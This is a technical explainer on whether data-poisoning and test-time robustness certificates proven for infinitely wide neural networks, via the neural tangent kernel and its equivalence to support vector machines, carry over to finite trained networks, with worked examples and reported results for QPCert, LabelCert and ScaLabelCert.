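# Do robustness certificates for infinitely wide neural networks hold for finite trained networks?

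## What does it mean to certify an infinitely wide network?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's prediction stays the same under every change an attacker is allowed to make, such as altering each pixel by at most 1% or changing at most five training labels. Most certificates apply to one particular neural network with its trained parameters. A smaller family applies to the idealised model that a network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. Training has an exact mathematical description in that limit, so researchers can prove things about it that they cannot prove about an ordinary network, including what would have happened if someone had tampered with the training data. These proofs do not automatically cover ordinary networks, whose layers have finite width.

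A neural network passes an input through successive layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce a loss, a measure of error on labelled examples. The width $w$ is the number of units in a hidden layer, or in the smallest hidden layer if their sizes differ. Much of the theory deals with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. The network then outputs a single number $f(x)$, whose sign gives the predicted class. The margin is how far the output is from the value at which the predicted class changes, which here is $|f(x)|$.

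### Certificates and failed attacks

A test-time attack changes the input of a trained model. The standard example is an image perturbation that is too small for a person to notice but changes the predicted class. One way to assess a defence is to run the strongest known attacks and count how often they succeed, but a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain that such tests are not enough because attackers have adapted to and broken many defences that looked sound when their designers first tested them.

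A certificate settles the matter by bounding the worst case. In the formulation that Li and colleagues use, the attacker may replace an input $x_0$ with any $x$ within distance $\epsilon$ of it. For each rival class $y'$, the verifier considers

$$\min_{x:\,\|x-x_0\|<\epsilon} \; f(x)_{y_0} - f(x)_{y'},$$

the smallest lead that the true class $y_0$ keeps over $y'$ anywhere in the permitted region. If this minimum is positive for every $y'$, no permitted input changes the prediction. The largest attack budget for which such a proof succeeds is the certified radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test points that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists at a given budget.

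Attacks give an upper bound on a model's true robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. Of those, a verifier certifies 60, and the best attack changes the prediction on 20. The model's accuracy under the worst possible attack then lies between 60% and 70%. An exact (or complete) certificate closes this gap, because it fails only where a successful attack exists. An incomplete certificate may also fail on robust points, but it never certifies a vulnerable one, except with a small stated probability if the method is probabilistic. Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so exact methods do not scale to networks of common size, and most practical verifiers compute a lower bound on the minimum instead.

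### When the attacker changes the training data

Data poisoning changes the features or labels of the training data before training. Label flipping is the special case in which only labels change. A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test input. None of these attacks requires access to the finished model. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) cites earlier work in which 60 US dollars would have been enough to poison several widely used web-scale datasets. It also cites an experiment on a small citation network in which flipping one label cut the accuracy of a graph neural network, which classifies the nodes of a graph, by more than 17%.

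With a test-time attack the function $f$ stays put and only its argument moves. With poisoning, every allowed change to the data produces a different trained network. The certifier has to solve a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\tilde D \in \mathcal{A}(D)} \; s \, f_{\theta(\tilde D)}(x) \quad \text{where } \theta(\tilde D) \text{ results from training on } \tilde D.$$

Here $D$ is the clean training set, $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the set of datasets the attacker can produce from it, and $s$ is the sign of the original prediction. A positive minimum proves that no dataset in $\mathcal{A}(D)$ changes that sign. Each evaluation of the objective requires a complete training run. With 100 binary labels and a budget of five flips, there are about 79 million possible datasets, and if the attacker can alter features by continuous amounts, there are infinitely many. Finding the minimum without trying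 every dataset is also hard. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, point out that two-level optimisation problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, and the inner level here is the training of a neural network.

Earlier poisoning certificates mostly avoided analyzing the training process. Some apply to a classifier that averages over random noise, others to an ensemble whose members train on separate portions of the data and vote. Because these guarantees cover the smoothed or voting classifier, they provide little information about how an ordinary network of a given architecture would respond. Certifying that network requires a description of how its training depends on its data.

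### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, supplied such a description for infinite width. A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to each pair of inputs, and a kernel method predicts by combining the training examples according to their similarity to the new input. The relevant similarity for a neural network comes out of the chain rule. Let $u(t)$ be the vector of the network's outputs on the $n$ training inputs at time $t$, let $y$ be their labels, and train on the squared loss with infinitely small steps. Then

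$$\frac{du}{dt} = -H(t)\,(u(t)-y), \qquad H_{ij}(t) = \langle \nabla_\theta f(x_i), \nabla_\theta f(x_j)\rangle .$$

A parameter change that corrects the output at $x_j$ also moves the output at $x_i$, by an amount that depends on the inner product of the two gradients. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) calls this inner product the empirical NTK when it is computed for one finite network. This kernel depends on the random initial parameters and changes during training, so the equation is correct but cannot be solved in advance.

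Jacot and colleagues proved that both difficulties vanish in the limit. The empirical NTK at initialisation converges to a fixed function,

$$\Theta(x,x') = \lim_{w\to\infty} \langle \nabla_\theta f(x), \nabla_\theta f(x')\rangle ,$$

which depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the initial parameters. It also stays constant throughout training. This limit is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK.

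The result depends on how the network scales its parameters. Under the NTK parametrisation every weight starts as a draw from a standard normal distribution, and each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the previous layer's width. A single weight then has very little influence on the output. Training can fit the data through tiny movements of a great many weights, and because each moves so little, the gradients hardly change. The collective effect on the output remains large. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and inputs of dimension $d$, the kernel has a simple form, which Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, give as

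$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac{\langle x,x'\rangle}{d}\cdot\frac{\pi-\arccos u}{\pi} + \frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{2\pi d}\sqrt{1-u^2},$$

with $u$ the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. No trained parameter appears in it.

Once $H(t)$ is a constant matrix $H^*$, with entries $\Theta(x_i,x_j)$, the training equation has an explicit solution. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, write the output after unlimited training as

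$$f_\infty(x) = \big(\Theta(x,x_1),\dots,\Theta(x,x_n)\big)\,(H^*)^{-1}\,y ,$$

provided that the network's output is zero at the start. This is kernel regression. (Without that condition a random contribution from the initial network remains, so theorists often shrink the initial output by a small multiplier.)

The limit is attractive for certifying against poisoning because the labels enter the formula linearly. The output is a sum of one contribution per training point, and flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Suppose four training points contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 at some test input, for an output of 0.9. The worst single flip turns 0.4 into $-0.4$ and lowers the output to 0.1. This is still positive, so the prediction provably survives any one flip. The worst pair of flips lowers the output to $-0.5$ and changes the class. The certified radius is therefore exactly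 one label, and computing it requires no retraining.

Classifiers more often use other losses. Chen and colleagues extended the equivalence to the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-y_i f(x_i))$, which penalises training points that the model classifies wrongly or with a margin below 1. They add a penalty on the size of the last layer's weights. In the infinite-width limit the trained network then coincides with a support vector machine, a classical kernel classifier, that uses the NTK as its kernel:

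$$f_\infty(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, y_i\, \Theta(x,x_i), \qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C,$$

where the constant $C$ sets the weight of the hinge loss against the penalty. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ minimise

$$-\sum_i \alpha_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} y_i y_j \alpha_i \alpha_j \Theta(x_i,x_j).$$

This is less convenient than kernel regression because a flipped label also changes the coefficients. But the problem is convex, so a short list of equations and inequalities describes its solutions exactly. The certificates by Gosch and colleagues and by Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the training run with these conditions.

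The same literature also uses a second kernel, which is the average product of an untrained, infinitely wide network's outputs at two inputs. The outputs follow a Gaussian process with this kernel as its covariance, and conditioning that process on the data gives the prediction of a Bayesian network. The NTK is built from gradients rather than outputs and describes gradient descent on all layers. Lee and colleagues show that this training does not in general produce samples from any Bayesian posterior.

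### Kernel regime and feature learning

A network trains in the kernel regime if its NTK barely changes during training. It then behaves like its own linear approximation around the initial parameters $\theta_0$,

$$f(\theta,x) \approx f(\theta_0,x) + \langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x),\, \theta-\theta_0\rangle ,$$

which is linear in the parameters although still nonlinear in the input. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. Width, they argue, is less the cause than scale is. For the squared loss, their criterion for laziness is that

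$$\|f_0-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2 f_0\|}{\|D f_0\|^2} \ll 1 ,$$

where $f_0$ is the initial output and $D$ and $D^2$ denote first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters. The quantity is small when the model can reach its targets before the curvature matters. If one multiplies a model's output by a factor $a$ while keeping the initial output near zero, the quantity falls as $1/a$, so almost any model with adjustable parameters becomes lazy at a large enough scale.

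The same analysis explains why the factor of one over the square root of width matters. Chizat and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer of width $w$, whose output is multiplied by $a(w)$, becomes lazy as $w$ grows if $w\,a(w)$ goes to infinity. The NTK choice, $a(w)=1/\sqrt{w}$, meets this condition. The choice $a(w)=1/w$ does not, and it leads to a different infinite-width limit in which the weights move substantially.

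In this other kind of training, called feature learning, the internal representation of the inputs changes substantially, and the empirical NTK changes with it. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a family of parametrisations, each of which specifies how the weight multipliers, initial variances and learning rate depend on width. Some make training unstable, and others leave the network's function unchanged from initialisation. Yang and Hu showed that each of the rest has an infinite-width limit that either changes the last hidden layer's representation or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The NTK parametrisation has a kernel limit, as does the standard parametrisation used in common software when the learning rate shrinks with width to keep training stable. A different parametrisation, which Yang and Hu call the maximal update parametrisation,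 has a feature-learning limit.

"Infinitely wide network" can refer to more than one limit, and an NTK certificate applies only to the kernel limit. When Yang and Hu computed word embeddings (vectors that represent words) for American cities and states, the embeddings in the kernel limit were essentially random, whereas those in the feature-learning limit separated cities from states. They stress that their result concerns the limit, and that a finite network in the standard parametrisation can and does learn features.

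Researchers disagreed from the start about how closely practical networks resemble the kernel limit. Lee and colleagues found excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linear approximations, including for a wide residual network, a common image architecture. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks lose accuracy when training is made lazy, and thought it unlikely that laziness explains deep learning's success on hard tasks. Both findings can be true, because the approximation may be good in some training set-ups and poor in the ones that perform best. For a certificate, the relevant set-up is the one used to train the network in question.

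### What transfer requires

Write $f_\infty(x; D)$ for the output of the kernel limit trained on data $D$, and $f_w(x; D)$ for the output of a finite network of width $w$ trained on the same data. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks that the rules permit, each a pair of a training set $\tilde D$ and a test input $\tilde x$. For a test-time attack only $\tilde x$ varies, for poisoning only $\tilde D$, and for a backdoor attack both. A certificate for the kernel limit proves that $f_\infty(\tilde x;\tilde D)$ has the same sign $s$ for every pair in $\mathcal{A}$. The certificate transfers if

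$$s\, f_w(\tilde x;\tilde D) > 0 \quad \text{for every } (\tilde D,\tilde x)\in\mathcal{A}.$$

For the certificate to transfer, the finite network's output must stay on the same side of the decision boundary as the kernel's under every allowed attack. This holds if the finite-width deviation, $|f_w-f_\infty|$, is smaller than the kernel's margin at each attack. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a deviation away from the boundary doesn't change the predicted class, however large it is.

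Whether a certificate for the kernel limit carries over to a finite network depends on the kernel's margin after the attack, which a worst-case attacker makes as small as possible. In the example with four training points, suppose that the finite network's output differs from the kernel's by 0.15. On clean data this is harmless, since the kernel's output is 0.9 and the finite network's is at least 0.75. After the worst label flip, the kernel's output is 0.1 and the finite network's may be $-0.05$. The certificate for one flip would then hold for the kernel limit but not for the network, even though the deviation is the same as on clean data.

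Similar average accuracy therefore does not establish transfer. Arora and colleagues compared convolutional networks with their exact infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With six layers and no pooling, the finite network reached 64.11% accuracy and the kernel 66.03%. Two models could have these accuracies and never err on the same image, in which case their predictions would differ on about 70% of the test set. Even if the predictions agreed more closely on clean test images, that would not show whether they also agree on attacked inputs or after training on poisoned data.

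Two models with the same kernel and the same accuracy can also have very different robustness certificates. Chen and colleagues trained two kernel models to tell handwritten zeros from ones, both with the NTK of a two-layer network. One was kernel regression without a penalty on the weights, and the other was a support vector machine. Both reached 99.95% accuracy, but the average certified radius against test-time attacks was 0.000033 for the first and 0.0081 for the second, a factor of about 244. These radii are lower bounds, so the true gap in robustness may be smaller or larger. A finite network resembles its kernel limit less closely than these two models resemble each other.

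Pointwise agreement is stronger evidence. Arora and colleagues proved that for a fixed training set and a fixed test input, a sufficiently wide network's output is close to the kernel's with high probability over the random initialisation. Their argument extends to any finite list of test inputs. An attacker, however, can choose from a continuum of inputs after the network is initialised. Even if the network probably agrees with the kernel on each attack, every initialisation could still have a few attacks on which they disagree, perhaps different ones each time. Transferring a certificate to a given network requires a guarantee that the network probably agrees with the kernel on all attacks at once, or at least that no disagreement is large enough to cross the decision boundary.

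When transfer fails, a certificate can falsely guarantee that a vulnerable finite network is robust. The opposite error occurs when the finite network is more robust than its kernel limit. An attack then changes the kernel's prediction but not the network's, so the certifier withholds a certificate that would have been true of the network. This second error is safer, but it still matters for some purposes. Sabanayagam and colleagues use exact certificates to rank architectures by worst-case robustness, and either error can make that ranking wrong for finite networks.

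They note that their certificate, exact at infinite width, "becomes incomplete" for a fixed network that is not wide enough. As Li and colleagues use the term, an incomplete certificate may miss robust points but does not certify vulnerable ones. The term therefore does not cover the more dangerous error of certifying a vulnerable point. Ruling out that error requires a bound on how far the finite network's output can deviate from the kernel's, and the bound must hold across the attack set and be smaller than the kernel's remaining margin.

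## How are data-poisoning certificates computed for infinitely wide networks?

In the kernel limit, a network trained on the hinge loss is a support vector machine (SVM), so the conditions that define the SVM's solution can replace the training run. The certifier adds these conditions to the attacker's optimisation problem and solves for the worst attack and the retrained model together.

Three methods work this way. QPCert, by Gosch and colleagues, certifies against changed features and backdoors. LabelCert, by Sabanayagam and colleagues, gives exact certificates against flipped labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, by Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), introduces ScaLabelCert. It is also exact for flipped labels and handles tens of thousands of training images, but only if the network fits its training data weakly.

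### The network as a support vector machine

All three methods start from the equivalence that Chen and colleagues proved. They train a network on

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12\|W\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big),$$

where $W$ holds the weights of the last layer. With infinitely small training steps, the output at any input $x$ then changes according to

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = -f_t(x) + C\sum_{i:\;y_i f_t(x_i)<1} y_i\,\hat\Theta_t(x,x_i),$$

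with $\hat\Theta_t$ the empirical NTK at time $t$. The term $-f_t(x)$ comes from the penalty. The output is linear in the last-layer weights, so shrinking those weights in proportion to their size shrinks the output in proportion too. The sum comes from the hinge loss and runs only over the training points that still incur it.

This equation holds at any width. An SVM trained by the same kind of descent follows the same equation, with its fixed kernel in place of $\hat\Theta_t$. As the width goes to infinity, the empirical NTK stops changing during training, the two equations coincide, and a network and an SVM that start from the same output converge to the same solution. The proof assumes that every layer is twice differentiable, but Chen and colleagues use ReLU networks in their experiments, and ReLU is not differentiable at zero. The finite-width theorems address whether the match holds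 at finite width.

The penalty also removes the initial network's random contribution, which remains in kernel regression without a penalty. The initial output decays as $e^{-t}$, so the solution that training approaches does not depend on it.

An infinitely wide network has infinitely many parameters, so the certifier cannot solve for them directly. It instead uses the dual problem, the convex problem given earlier for the SVM's coefficients, which has one variable $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$ for each training point.

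The data enter this problem in two places. The labels appear as $y_i$, and the features appear only inside the kernel $\Theta$.

### From two levels to one

Let a tilde mark whatever the attacker may have changed, and let $s$ be the sign of the prediction on clean data. The certifier wants to know whether

$$\min_{\tilde y,\,\tilde\Theta,\,\alpha}\; s\sum_i \alpha_i\,\tilde y_i\,\tilde\Theta(x,x_i)$$

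is positive, where $\tilde y$ and $\tilde\Theta$ range over what the attacker can produce and $\alpha$ must solve the dual problem for those labels and that kernel. The requirement on $\alpha$ is the second level, and it stands for retraining.

The coefficients must be recomputed when the labels change, because keeping those from the clean model, though much easier, gives wrong answers. For example, a training set might consist of three copies of the same point, all labelled $+1$, with the kernel equal to 1 between any two of them and between each of them and the test input. With $C=1$, training gives coefficients that sum to 1, for instance one third each, so the output is 1. If an attacker flipped one label and the coefficients stayed at one third, the output would fall to $\tfrac13+\tfrac13-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$. Retraining instead raises all three coefficients to 1, so the more heavily weighted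 clean copies offset the flipped one and the output returns to $1+1-1=1$.

To include retraining, the certifier replaces "$\alpha$ solves the dual problem" with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which identify the solutions of a convex problem by equations and inequalities. For the SVM they introduce two further non-negative variables for each training point:

$$\tilde y_i f(x_i) - 1 = u_i - v_i,\qquad u_i\,\alpha_i=0,\qquad v_i\,(C-\alpha_i)=0 .$$

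The variable $u_i$ measures how far a training point exceeds the target margin of 1, and $v_i$ measures how far it falls short. Points that exceed the target have coefficient zero and don't influence the model, while points that fall short have the largest permitted coefficient, $C$. Only a point exactly on the target can have a coefficient in between.

The replacement is exact because KKT conditions completely characterise the solutions of a convex problem if some point satisfies all its inequalities strictly. Here $\alpha_i=C/2$ is such a point, however the attacker has changed the data. The dual problem can have several solutions, as it does for the three copies, but they all give the same predictions, so it does not matter which one the certifier's program finds.

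What remains is a problem with one level but with awkward products such as $u_i\alpha_i=0$. Each of these is really an either-or statement, and a variable $p_i$ that can only be 0 or 1 expresses it in linear form:

$$u_i\le M_i\,p_i,\qquad \alpha_i\le C(1-p_i).$$

If $p_i=1$, the coefficient must be zero and the point may exceed the target. If $p_i=0$, the point cannot exceed the target. A second such variable handles $v_i$ the same way.

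The constant $M_i$ must be large enough to keep every true solution. For general two-level problems, checking this is at least as hard as solving the problem. The SVM is easier because no coefficient can exceed $C$. The output at a training point therefore lies between $-B_i$ and $B_i$, where $B_i=C\sum_j|\Theta(x_i,x_j)|$. A point can exceed the target by at most $B_i-1$ and fall short of it by at most $B_i+1$. Sabanayagam and colleagues prove that using these values for label flipping excludes no true solution. Gosch and colleagues derive similar values for feature poisoning, where the kernel can vary.

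The problem is now close to a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has a linear objective and linear constraints and requires some variables to be integers. Commercial solvers find the true minimum of such programs, though in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the number of integer variables. The remaining obstacle is that the attacker's changes still multiply the coefficients $\alpha_i$. The kind of attack determines whether a linear program can express those products exactly.

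### Changed features and backdoors: QPCert

An attacker who changes features changes the kernel, so the products have the form $\alpha_j\tilde\Theta(x_i,x_j)$. Both factors vary continuously, and no set of linear constraints captures such a product exactly. QPCert replaces it with an interval. If the attacker can push a kernel entry no lower than $\Theta^L_{ij}$ and no higher than $\Theta^U_{ij}$, the program introduces a variable $Z_{ij}$ for the product and requires only that

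$$\alpha_j\,\Theta^L_{ij}\;\le\; Z_{ij}\;\le\;\alpha_j\,\Theta^U_{ij}.$$

The interval comes from the attack budget. Suppose the attacker may change every feature of certain training points by at most $\delta$. Every kernel that Gosch and colleagues treat depends on the features only through inner products, and if the attacker adds $p_i$ to one input and $p_j$ to another, their inner product changes by

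$$\langle p_i,x_j\rangle+\langle x_i,p_j\rangle+\langle p_i,p_j\rangle,$$

which lies within $\delta\|x_j\|_1+\delta\|x_i\|_1+\delta^2 d$ of zero, where $d$ is the number of features and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. These ranges can be wide. For two inputs with 384 features of size 0.05 each, a budget of $\delta=0.01$ lets the inner product move by 0.42, while the inner product itself is at most 0.96. Gosch and colleagues then carry the bounds through the formula for the NTK. A backdoor attack needs no separate treatment: the attacker also controls the test input, so the intervals for the entries $\Theta(x,x_j)$ become wider.

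QPCert is a relaxation, so its program allows everything the attacker can do and some things the attacker cannot. For example, moving a training point closer to the test input may take it further from a second training point, but the program can use the highest possible similarity to both, even though no single position of the point achieves this. It can even assign one kernel entry two different values, because it bounds $\alpha_j\tilde\Theta(x_i,x_j)$ and $\alpha_i\tilde\Theta(x_j,x_i)$ separately. A positive minimum still proves that the prediction is robust, since the program covers every real attack, but a negative minimum is inconclusive because it may come from a kernel that no dataset could produce.

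Gosch and colleagues prove that their bounds on the kernel entries are tight for networks with linear activations, meaning that some attack reaches each individual bound. The relaxation arises because a single attack may not reach all the bounds at once.

The program has two binary variables for each labelled training point, so it suits tasks with few labels. Gosch and colleagues applied it to classifying nodes in a graph. In Cora-ML, a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and a language model computes 384 features from each paper's abstract. They made a binary version, Cora-MLb, by keeping the two largest classes, and labelled 10 nodes per class, leaving 1,215 unlabelled. A second binary graph, drawn from Wikipedia, also had 10 labelled nodes per class. With 20 labelled nodes, the program has 541 variables, 40 of them binary. On synthetic graphs of 200 nodes,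 they used 40 labels per class. In every case they certified the infinite-width limit by applying QPCert to an SVM with the network's NTK, and they did not train a finite network.

In one test the attacker could alter the features of all 20 labelled nodes. Most earlier poisoning certificates assume the attacker can replace controlled data with anything, which would reduce certified accuracy in this test to zero. Because QPCert limits the size of each change, it still certified a useful share of the test nodes. Every graph network did better than a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which classifies each node from its own features without using the edges.

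The attacker may also poison unlabelled nodes. This cannot affect the training of an MLP, which uses only labelled nodes, but it changes a graph network's kernel because the network mixes the features of neighbouring nodes. Even so, when the attacker controlled a tenth of the unlabelled nodes in Cora-MLb, nearly all the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than the MLP for budgets up to about $\delta=0.1$.

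To test how loose the relaxation is, Gosch and colleagues attacked the same SVM with a gradient-based method that differentiates through the SVM's training. At small budgets, the attack succeeded on almost every node that QPCert could not certify. At larger budgets, more nodes were neither certified nor successfully attacked, so neither method shows whether they are robust. This makes architectures harder to compare. For example, the simplified graph convolutional network (SGC), which has no nonlinear function between its layers, did especially well, but Gosch and colleagues suspect that the reason may be a tighter certificate rather than a more robust model.

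### Flipped labels: LabelCert

When the attacker changes only labels, the kernel consists of known constants. The unknown products are now of the form $\alpha_i\tilde y_i$, and a label can only be $+1$ or $-1$. Linear constraints can express the product of a two-valued variable and a bounded continuous one exactly. LabelCert introduces $z_i$ for the product and requires

$$0\le \alpha_i-z_i\le C(1-\tilde y_i),\qquad 0\le \alpha_i+z_i\le C(1+\tilde y_i).$$

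If $\tilde y_i=1$, the first condition forces $z_i=\alpha_i$, and if $\tilde y_i=-1$, the second forces $z_i=-\alpha_i$. The KKT conditions also contain products $\tilde y_i z_j$, which the same technique removes because $z_j$ is bounded. A final linear constraint limits the number of flipped labels.

Each step is exact, so the minimum is positive if and only if no permitted set of label flips changes the prediction. The optimization problem needs three binary variables for each labelled point, one for its label and two for the either-or conditions.

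Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert on infinitely wide graph networks, again with 10 labelled nodes per class in the binary graphs. On Cora-MLb, a budget of 5% of the labels therefore means flipping one of the 20 labels. At that budget, APPNP, which spreads predictions along the edges of the graph, had a certified accuracy of 79.1%. GraphSAGE, which adds up the features of neighbouring nodes, had 52.8%, and the MLP had 22.7%. By four flips, no architecture had any certified predictions left.

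With more classes, one label could matter even more. In the six-class version of Citeseer, another citation network, each class had 20 labelled nodes, 120 in total. A standard graph convolutional network (GCN) classified 66.0% of test nodes correctly, but only 10.7% both correctly and robustly against one label flip. For the SGC, the figures were 65.3% and 35.3%. Because the certificate is exact, each of the other correctly classified nodes has a training label whose change, followed by retraining, alters the infinitely wide model's prediction, so the low numbers do not come from a weak proof method.

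The 20-label experiments are small enough to check directly by retraining on every possible relabelling. Sabanayagam and colleagues describe this as infeasible beyond one or two flips, which seems too pessimistic for 20 binary labels. There are only 6,195 ways to flip up to four of them, and each requires solving an SVM problem with 20 variables. With 120 binary labels there are about 8.5 million ways, and the integer program becomes much more useful.

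These radii apply to each test node separately, so different nodes may fail under different attacks. A real attacker has to choose one set of label flips before training, and the same set affects all test nodes. Suppose flipping one label changes only the prediction for node A, and flipping another changes only the prediction for node B. Neither node can be certified on its own against one flip, but any single flip leaves at least one of the two predictions unchanged. LabelCert's collective version computes this kind of guarantee by adding a binary variable for each test node to record whether its prediction changes, then maximising the number of changes that a single attack can cause.

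For Cora-MLb, the table shows the percentage of 50 test predictions that are guaranteed not to change under the worst single attack, averaged over five random draws of the data. The percentage includes both correct and incorrect predictions.

| Architecture | 1 flip | 2 flips | 4 flips | 6 flips | 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 46.0 | 42.0 | 8.4 |
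| APPNP | 89.6 | 62.4 | 42.8 | 38.8 | 0.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4 | 56.8 | 45.2 | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| MLP | 66.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 34.4 | 17.2 |

At four flips, no single node's prediction can be certified, but no attack can change more than about 60% of the predictions. The collective guarantee does not identify which predictions will stay the same, because that depends on the attack. The share guaranteed to stay the same falls very little between four and six flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues found such plateaus on several datasets and do not know their cause.

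They use results of this kind to rank architectures. The results are exact for each kernel model on each draw of the data, but the averages still vary between draws, which limits how much exactness helps with the ranking. With one flip, APPNP is 3.2 percentage points ahead of the GCN, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The MLP's deficit of 20.4 points is clearer.

The rankings also mix the effect of the architecture with that of the constant $C$, which cross-validation set to 0.5 for APPNP and to 0.0075 for GraphSAGE. Gosch and colleagues had found on synthetic graphs that $C$ hardly affects accuracy but can strongly affect certified robustness. Part of the gap between 79.1% and 52.8% may therefore come from the different values of $C$ rather than from how the networks use the graph.

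LabelCert is too slow for large problems. A certificate for one node of Cora-MLb took from seconds to minutes. A collective certificate took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days in rare cases. The exact multi-class version did not finish in reasonable time on the full Cora-ML graph, so Sabanayagam and colleagues used a relaxed version, which took about 20 minutes per node. On Citeseer, where they could run both versions, the results were almost identical.

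### Weak fitting and fast certificates: ScaLabelCert

Most of LabelCert's cost comes from the coefficients, which shift whenever a label changes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a condition under which they do not shift at all:

$$\max_i\sum_{j=1}^n|\Theta(x_i,x_j)|\;\le\;\frac1C .$$

If $C$ is this small, then $\alpha_i=C$ for every training point, whatever the labels. The proof takes one line. The derivative of the dual objective with respect to $\alpha_i$ is

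$$\sum_j y_iy_j\alpha_j\Theta(x_i,x_j)-1\;\le\; C\sum_j|\Theta(x_i,x_j)|-1\;\le\;0,$$

so raising a coefficient never makes the objective worse, and the minimum lies where all of them are as large as the constraint allows.

The left side of the condition, multiplied by $C$, is the largest output the model could have at any training point. The condition keeps this output from exceeding 1, so no training point can exceed the target margin and lose its influence. For the three identical training points, it requires $C\le\tfrac13$. At $C=\tfrac13$ the clean output is still 1, but flipping one label now lowers it to $\tfrac13$, because the clean copies already have the largest coefficient they can get.

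With equal coefficients the prediction becomes

$$\operatorname{sign}\sum_i y_i\,\Theta(x,x_i).$$

Every training label counts in proportion to the similarity between its input and the test input, and the training points have no effect on one another's weight. Very little of training is left in this formula. If the initial output is zero, the equation of Chen and colleagues gives

$$f_t(x)=(1-e^{-t})\,C\sum_i y_i\,\Theta(x,x_i),$$

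so the sign of every prediction is settled as soon as training starts, and further training only enlarges the output. The constant $C$ has no effect on the sign, but it does scale the output. A very small $C$ therefore means very small margins in absolute terms, which matters for any comparison with a finite network.

The certificate now requires only sorting and adding. Suppose that seven training points contribute

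$$0.5,\quad 0.4,\quad 0.4,\quad 0.3,\quad 0.3,\quad -0.2,\quad -0.1$$

to the sum at some test input, where a positive number supports the current prediction. The total is 1.6. Since a flip changes the total by twice the size of the contribution, flipping the largest one lowers it to 0.6, and the prediction stands. Flipping one of the 0.4s as well lowers it to $-0.2$, and the class changes. The certified radius is therefore one flip. No cleverer choice exists, since any other single flip lowers the total by less than the first one did, and flipping a negative contribution would raise it. In general, the smallest successful attack consists of the largest contributions, taken in order until together they exceed half of the total.

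The method extends to more than two classes. The model scores each class by adding up the kernel values of the training points with that label and predicts the class with the highest score. For each rival class, the certifier computes the fewest label flips that would raise the rival's score above the predicted class's. Relabeling a training point with a positive kernel value as the rival class narrows the gap by twice that value if the point had the predicted class's label, and by the value once if it had a third class's label. The smallest count over all rivals is the fewest flips that can change the prediction, and the certified radius is one less.

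The certifier does not need to check whether the rival also beats all the other classes. If a third class ends up on top, that class has also overtaken the predicted one without needing more flips, and the minimum already includes it. The running time for $n$ training points and $K$ classes grows as $K\,n\log n$, far below the exponential worst case of LabelCert.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that such a small $C$ may not maximize accuracy, but they report that accuracy remains competitive. The limit on $C$ tightens as the dataset grows, because the sum in the condition runs over all training points. With 50,000 images and kernel entries of average size 0.5, $C$ could be at most 0.00004.

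Kernel regression with a penalty offers a way around this. Its output is linear in the labels at any strength of the penalty, so the same sorting procedure works once each kernel value $\Theta(x,x_i)$ gives way to the corresponding entry of

$$(H^*+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x),$$

where $H^*$ is the kernel matrix of the training set, $\Theta(X,x)$ lists the similarities between the training points and the test input, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The matrix inverse takes into account how training points affect each other, which the small-$C$ SVM leaves out. It also makes the computation expensive for large datasets. For a single model trained on all the data, Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore ran this version only on the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens.

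ScaLabelCert is designed partly to improve certificates for voting ensembles, whose members train on separate portions of the data. The standard certificate for such an ensemble assumes that one label flip can change a member's vote. Suppose that ten members vote seven to three, with ties going to the leading class. The attacker has to switch three votes, so the standard certificate guarantees the prediction against only two flips. If ScaLabelCert shows that at least 20 flips are needed to change any member's vote, the ensemble withstands 59.

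With infinitely wide members, this made a large difference when the portions were few and large. For an ensemble of 10 kernel regression models on CIFAR-10 images, half of the correctly classified test images withstood at least 219 flips, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model, so it is unclear whether splitting the data helps.

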